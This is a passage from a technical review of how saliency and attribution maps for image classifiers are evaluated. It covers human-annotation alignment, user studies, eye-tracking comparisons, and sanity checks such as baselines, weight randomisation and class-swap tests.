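Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, score a network by averaging its agreement with human annotations over many decisions:

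$$EA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

$A_i$ is either the pointing game score or Shared Interest, which is the IoU between the human mask and the part of the map above a threshold. The masks come from existing annotations, such as object boxes, and show where something is, whereas ClickMe maps show what people consider important.

The average can reveal a shortcut that accuracy does not. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits and trained one network on images where the colour indicated the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both were over 98% accurate on test images where the colour indicated the digit. On these images, the map peaked on the digit 69.9% of the time for the network trained with random colours, but only 4.8% of the time for the network trained with indicative colours, whose map peaked on the square 93.7%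 of the time. That network's accuracy fell to 46.1% on test images with random colours.

The choice of mask matters more with faces. Two networks learned to detect smiles, one from balanced photographs and one from photographs in which hair colour nearly always predicted whether the person was smiling. The second network's map never peaked on the mouth, but even the first network's map did in only 26.3% of images. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut.

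Bang and colleagues then trained three more networks on the balanced photographs, all with the same design, and compared their maps with masks for several parts of the face:

| Share of maps that peak on | Mouth | Nose | Skin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% | 93% |
| Network B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% | 92% |
| Network C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% | 93% |

Someone with only a mouth mask would conclude that network B had the same problem as the network that relied on hair. With all the masks, network B seems to use the middle of the face, which also changes when people smile. The method therefore requires knowing every region that would be a legitimate reason for the decision, but it doesn't require guessing which shortcut a network might have learned.

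In a larger comparison of 195 ImageNet networks, the pointing game and Shared Interest ranked the networks similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Average IoU depended heavily on the attribution method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. As a baseline, a map that marks the whole image would have an IoU of about 0.55, close to the top of the Grad-CAM range, because ImageNet's boxes cover about 55% of the average image.

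Some networks had high accuracy but low alignment, and others had the reverse. Alignment also didn't predict how well a network's features transferred to a different classification task. A map can highlight an apple even when the network relies on the wrong property, such as the apple's red colour.

### Which map people prefer

Preference studies are easy to run, and new methods still rely on them. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) attributes a decision to shapes in the image instead of to pixels. Participants in its user study found these explanations easy to use and preferred them to those of standard methods. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a gradient map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

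These answers are useful for designing a display, but none of them depends on whether the map is correct. A map with clean outlines can be pleasant to read even when it is wrong. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) argues that when a map only partly covers an object, people's judgement of whether the two align can vary with how the map is drawn.

Asking people which object a map is about gives answers that can be marked right or wrong. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) did this with 200 participants, using photographs that contained at least two kinds of object and hiding the text prompt behind each map. An answer counts as right if it matches the class in the prompt, so if the network actually used a different object, a faithful map would lead people to an answer that counts as wrong.

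### Do maps help people judge a prediction?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its map and decided whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the class they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had predicted. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 25% in the last two rows.

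| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| Picked the correct class | 71% | 26% | 51% | 30% |
| Picked the network's prediction | 69% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their studies had no group that judged predictions without a map, so some of the belief may come from a general tendency to agree with a computer.

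The four-way task gave a clearer result. When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified its prediction about half the time, but they identified the correct class no more often than by guessing. The maps therefore carried some information about the network's prediction but almost none about the correct class.

People's confidence in a prediction was also unrelated to how well the map scored on the pointing game, attribution localisation or IoU. A better localisation score is therefore poor evidence that a map will help people using it, at least in this task.

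### Learning to predict the network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used experiments with 1,150 participants to test whether people could learn a network's rules from its maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted its output on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can give away the answer, for instance by being brighter for one class, without teaching anything about the network.

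Each group used only one method. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what is visually conspicuous in the image, computed without the network, to control for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

The first network classified images as huskies or wolves and relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third, an ImageNet ResNet50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

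| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Conspicuous regions only | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image, was the only one of the six methods tested that helped significantly with both huskies and leaves. Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, where readers needed to notice the background, but its gain on leaves was not significant. No method helped with the foxes.

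Colin, Fel and colleagues found that faithfulness, measured by removing the most important pixels, didn't explain when maps helped. Its relation to usefulness was weak and possibly negative. The visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. If maps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know whether the network used their shape, size or colour. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three pairs of classes, and testing six methods on each pair doesn't add independent pairs.

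### Do people reward what they expect to see?

A common objection to human studies is that people favour maps that match their own reasoning. This objection applies directly to preference ratings, and also to comparisons with ClickMe if one uses them to judge the map instead of the network.

Prediction tasks largely avoid this problem because they score people on how well they predict the network's output. In the husky experiment, the network was wrong on half of the images, so a participant who just named the animal would have predicted the network's answer correctly only half the time. People who saw Grad-CAM maps reached 82%, which they could not have done by favouring maps that highlighted the animal.

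Testing whether a map helps people predict the network's output works only if the test includes enough images where the network departs from what people expect. If a network is right 95% of the time on easy photographs, anyone who recognises the objects can predict its output almost perfectly without a map. The score also depends on the reader, so a faithful map can fail because people can't interpret it. Prediction accuracy therefore measures how useful a map is to people, and testing its faithfulness still requires experiments on the network itself.

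### Human evidence about different layers

One eye-tracking study does compare human gaze with maps from different layers. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) recorded where 45 people first looked in 420 photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 blocks and checked whether the average fixation fell in the same block as the highest point of a Grad-CAM map. They made the maps from early, middle and late layers of ResNet18 and of vNet, a network whose receptive fields grow with depth roughly as they do in the human visual system.

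The match was highest in early layers, fell in middle layers and rose again in late ones. At the late layer it was 17.1% for vNet and 11.7% for ResNet18, compared with 6.25% for a block chosen at random. But almost all average fixations fell in the four central blocks, so choosing one of those at random would match about a quarter of the time, more often than either network's late layer.

Grid size may also affect the comparison between layers. Only 9 of the 49 cell centres in ResNet18's last grid (18%) lie in the central blocks, which make up 25% of the image. A random peak would therefore land there less often at the late layer than on a fine grid. Van Dyck and colleagues compared blocks because they had found the general problem of mismatched resolutions, but using blocks doesn't remove this effect.

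A match with gaze also doesn't establish that a layer represents meaning, because first glances may go to strong edges and contrasts, to which shallow layers also respond. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which introduced Clicktionary, found that the regions people consider important are at best weakly related to those that attract attention. Gaze also depends on the task. In examples from *HumanVQA* (2026), people who read a question before seeing the picture looked mostly at the relevant regions, while people who saw the picture first looked around more widely.

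The preference and prediction studies don't compare layers, so their results apply mainly to the layer each method uses by default. That layer is the input for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) calls Grad-CAM the most common method in comparisons between people and convolutional networks.

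The best layer may depend on the task, since a coarse map was enough to show reliance on snow in the husky experiment but may have been too blurred to show veins in the leaf experiment. However, the methods differ in more than their layer. A direct test would repeat both experiments with LayerCAM at stages 2, 3 and 4 of one ResNet-50, give each group of participants maps from a single stage, and compare how well the groups predict the network's behaviour.

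## Ruling out false signs of alignment

An attribution map can match an object's outline, and a unit can match a concept, for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, because a map that scores no better than a blob in the middle of the image needs no further testing.

### Maps made without a network

A uniform attribution map shows how much of a score comes from the size of the mask, because its attribution localisation equals the share of the image that the mask covers. Rank accuracy is the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie in the mask. Its expected value for a random ranking is also the share of the image that the mask covers.

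In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) measured rank accuracy on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. The table shows the range of their results for nine convolutional networks, with the chance level added for comparison.

| | Chance | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.357–0.458 | 0.328–0.358 |
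| COVID infections | 0.181 | 0.219–0.349 | 0.201–0.235 |
| Collapsed lungs | 0.014 | 0.009–0.024 | 0.018–0.032 |

Most of these scores are only a little above chance. Scores are near zero for the collapsed-lung images. The networks may rely on something outside the marked area in these images, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest, but an uninformative map would also score near zero because the masks are tiny.

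They also propose a score that averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask with the share of negative attribution outside it. On the pet photographs, they report that Grad-CAM, which has no negative values, clearly beats a baseline of 0. Grad-CAM scores 0.17 to 0.23 on the convolutional networks, but a uniform positive map would score about 0.15, half the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so most of Grad-CAM's apparent lead comes from the choice of baseline.

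Comparing a map's score with that of a centred blob helps detect scores that come from the way people take photographs. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and large objects cover the middle anyway. A square object that fits in the frame and covers more than a quarter of the image must contain the centre, so pointing at the centre always hits it. With the pointing game's 15-pixel margin, this threshold falls to about 19%. The blob also does well on attribution localisation. If its standard deviation is a sixth of the image's width, a centred square covering 30% of the image contains about 81% of the blob's attribution, compared with 30% for a uniform map.

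This baseline matters most for deep layers, whose maps often look like a smooth blob anyway. If a map no longer scores higher than the blob on photographs with off-centre objects, its earlier advantage probably came from the objects' position.

For shallow layers, the more important comparison is with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some attribution maps look strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. To explain this, the paper analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, random weights and an output that sums all the activations after the ReLU. In this network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights connecting it to active units.

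A one-dimensional version shows how this draws edges. Take a kernel with weights −1, 2 and −0.5 and a row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 5:

| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In flat areas, whether dark or bright, every unit is on and the gradient is the sum of the weights, 0.5. The unit centred on the last dark pixel receives −1 + 2 − 2.5 = −1.5 and switches off. This changes the gradient at three pixels around the jump, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

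Trained shallow units also respond to local contrast, and their grid is fine enough to show thin lines. If a photograph's background is out of focus, most of the sharp edges lie on the object, so an edge map scores well against the object's mask. A shallow map that mostly tracks edges follows outlines and fur but leaves smooth areas of the object empty. It also correlates strongly with the edge map and matches the mask no better than the edge map does. All these baselines need the same grid and stretching as the map they are compared with.

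### An untrained network

The next comparison is with a network of the same architecture with random weights. It identifies results that come from the architecture and the images rather than training. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that untrained networks produce representations useful for tasks such as removing noise from photographs.

An untrained layer can also score high on neighbour tests. A layer with many random kernels roughly preserves which image patches are similar in colour and texture, so the nearest neighbours of a fluffy bird head would often be other fluffy things. In the earlier example from the bird pool, the trained layer returned bird heads at 3.5 times the chance rate. If an untrained layer returned 4 bird heads in 10, that would already be twice the chance rate, and training would account for a factor of only 1.75. The bird-head example from Han and colleagues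 doesn't include a comparison with an untrained layer.

Unit scores need the same control. A random kernel may weight blue positively and red negatively, so it responds most to blue areas, many of which are sky. If sky covers 5% of all pixels, this unit passes Network Dissection's overlap threshold when at least about 42% of its mask lies on sky. The method also picks the best of more than a thousand concepts for each unit, so even a meaningless unit has many chances to pass. Counting the detectors in the untrained layer, with activation thresholds recomputed for that layer, shows how many to expect without training.

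Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate a child's age from hand X-rays and computed Guided Backprop attribution maps for one X-ray, once with the trained weights and once with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so neither could help anyone find out what the trained network had learned.

Each layer needs its own untrained baseline, because layers differ in number of channels and receptive field size even before training. A score that rises with depth is evidence of learning only if it doesn't rise the same way in the untrained network.

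### Weight randomisation

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the weights of trained networks in stages. In the cascading version, they started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked back towards the input, recomputing the map after each step. This took 17 steps in Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A map that hardly changes when weights are randomised can't be explaining what those weights contribute.

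Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same throughout. For integrated gradients and input × gradient, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. The rank correlation between signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the bird in the photograph remained visible after many randomization steps. These methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image can still be seen in the map even if the gradient is random.

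In a second experiment, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. This control is stricter than using an untrained network because the weights have been trained, but on labels unrelated to the images.

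### What top-down randomisation leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the cascading test can't rank methods. They found that Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on it but clearly beat gradient methods on a test that blurs the highest-scoring patches and measures the drop in the class score.

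Noise can make an attribution method appear to pass a test of whether its maps change with the network's weights, because noise lowers the similarity between maps. Suppose a map consists of a stable pattern with variance 1 and noise with variance 3, and that changing the weights replaces only the noise. The correlation between the old and new maps is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which looks like a pass although the pattern hasn't changed. Binder and colleagues prove that pure noise gets the best possible expected score among maps that aren't negatively correlated, and that switching to other common similarity measures doesn't help.

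The other reason is that the layers below the randomised ones still work. If they don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, no layer above can use it, and a correct map leaves the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If 10 activations of size 10 and 90 of size 1 feed a unit with random weights, and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 9% of the time. Shortcut connections preserve even more of the original signal. When the team randomised one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

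This objection to rankings is convincing, but it doesn't justify trusting Guided Backprop, whose maps barely change with the class being explained. A map can do well in a blurring test just by covering the object. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, and recommend using the weight-change test only to detect whether the map changes at all.

Both problems are worse for a shallow map. If the map comes from stage 2 and only later layers are randomized, the stage 2 activations stay the same and only the weights that combine them change. Positions where no channel is active stay at zero, and positions where many channels are strongly active tend to keep large values, positive or negative. A correct map may therefore change little, while a map built from noisy gradients will change a lot regardless of what it shows.

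Two separate randomisation tests are more informative here. The first randomises only the layers after stage 2, to test whether the map depends on how the network uses that stage's features. The second randomises only the layers up to and including stage 2, to test whether the map depends on what those layers learned. A map that passes only the first test may be showing edges, with all its class-specific information coming from the later layers.

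### Later versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image, and randomises the network from the input upwards. Gradient methods then look worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, and the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrinks from about 0.38 to 0.34. The drop is small, so this noise explains only part of the gap.

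Their other version avoids comparing maps directly. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the entropy $\xi$ of the map's values:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map after randomisation. No method came out ahead across all the networks and datasets. The measure uses only the distribution of values, so a map that moved to a completely different part of the image could still score zero.

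Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly changes how researchers run and report the randomisation test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for randomising layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. When layers were randomised one at a time, one layer left a correlation of 0.92 and the other three left about 0.1, so testing only a single layer can mislead. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the layers step by step and measures the similarity at each depth, but tabulates only the results for a fully random network.

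The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 between its versions before and after randomisation, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values usually have high cosine similarity. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

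It also helps to measure accuracy after randomisation, to confirm that the network changed. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), also on a vision transformer, reports that accuracy on bird species fell from 92.0% to 1.5% while the correlation between the maps fell to zero. Without the accuracy figure, a high correlation could mean either that the map does not depend on the weights or that the network still works.

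*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the cascading test to a network that detects diseases in photographs of leaves. With only the classifier randomised, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and warns against taking its higher rate of pointing at lesions at face value. The warning is sensible, but the comparison between the methods is weaker than it looks, because SmoothGrad averages away noise, which keeps its maps more similar. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which one method's maps kept a correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised. Those layers determine the class scores, so the maps can't show why one class scored higher than another.

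Passing is only a minimum requirement, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out in its reporting checklist.

### Swapping the class

A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight whatever object is present. One can check for this by computing a map for each class in a photograph that contains two, such as a cat and a dog. Han and colleagues show one such example for ResNet-50, in which their method separates the animals and the other methods produce nearly identical maps. However, their method subtracts the average over all classes before drawing the map, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

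With masks for both animals, the check becomes a number. Let $c_{\text{cat}}$ and $c_{\text{dog}}$ be the shares of the cat map that fall on the cat and on the dog, and $d_{\text{cat}}$ and $d_{\text{dog}}$ the same shares of the dog map:

$$\text{swap score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c_{\text{cat}} - c_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{dog}} - d_{\text{cat}}\big)$$

If the cat map puts 0.6 on the cat and 0.1 on the dog, and the dog map puts 0.5 on the dog and 0.2 on the cat, the score is 0.4. Any method that produces the same map for both classes, including the uniform map, the blob and the edge detector, scores 0.

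In a class-swap test, the maps should explain the scores before the softmax, not the probabilities after it. If cat and dog are the only likely classes, their probabilities sum to almost 1, so their gradients are nearly exact opposites and the maps differ even in an untrained network. The classes should also look different. Two dog breeds share much of their evidence, so similar maps may be correct. Even without these problems, a good swap score at a shallow layer doesn't show that the layer itself distinguishes the classes, as in Relevance-CAM's zebra and elephant example.

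### Agreement with a mask and effect on the output

A map that passes all these checks may still highlight pixels that hardly affect the output. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, test this for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They replace the top 20% of pixels by attribution inside the object's mask with an average value and record the relative fall in the target class's average probability inside the mask. They then repeat this with the top 20% outside the mask.

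The table compares two ways of making the maps. One multiplies each activation by its gradient. The other masks the cells of a grid one at a time and records how much the same probability falls. Stability is the correlation between maps before and after small changes to the image. SBD and VOC are collections of labelled photographs.

| | Gradient, SBD | Masking, SBD | Gradient, VOC | Masking, VOC |
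|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after removing pixels inside | 0.223 | 0.453 | 0.287 | 0.522 |
| Absolute change after removing pixels outside | 0.268 | 0.177 | 0.982 | 0.249 |
| Stability | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.978 | 0.821 |

Masking finds pixels with about twice the effect of those found by the gradient map, but its maps are less stable. Part of this advantage arises because masking chooses pixels by nearly the same operation that the test uses. This also helps explain why the team's own method, which combines the two kinds of map, beat the gradient map on pixels inside the object in all 17 runs.

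The high value of 0.982 comes from one network, DeepLabV3, where the average change was about 2.6. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so changes this large must come from images where removing the background raised the probability of the target class. Absolute values don't show whether the background raised or lowered that probability.

A large effect outside the mask, which Sakib and colleagues treat as a fault, could equally mean that the map is faithful. If a network recognises boats partly by the water, a faithful map will highlight the water, and removing it should change the output.

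These scores also don't measure agreement with the mask. The test ranks the pixels inside and outside separately, so a map with 90% of its attribution on the object and one with 10% get identical results if the order within each area is the same. Agreement and effect therefore need separate measurements, and the combination is what helps to interpret a map:

| | Removing the top pixels changes the output | Removing them changes little |
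|---|---|---|
| Map mostly on the object | The network uses the highlighted part of the object | The map may only follow edges or the centre, or other parts provide the same evidence |
| Map mostly off the object | The network uses the background, like the printed cross in the X-rays | The map is probably wrong |

For each layer, a useful report would give the mask score alongside the scores of the uniform, centred, edge and untrained baselines. It would also give the signed change in the class score after removing a fixed number of top pixels, and the change after removing the same number at random. The top pixels should come from the whole image, as in ROAD, because choosing them only inside the mask would hide any reliance on the background. The report would also give the number of images in each cell, because averages can mislead. A layer with half its images in the top left cell and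 half in the bottom right can have the same averages as one split between the other two cells.
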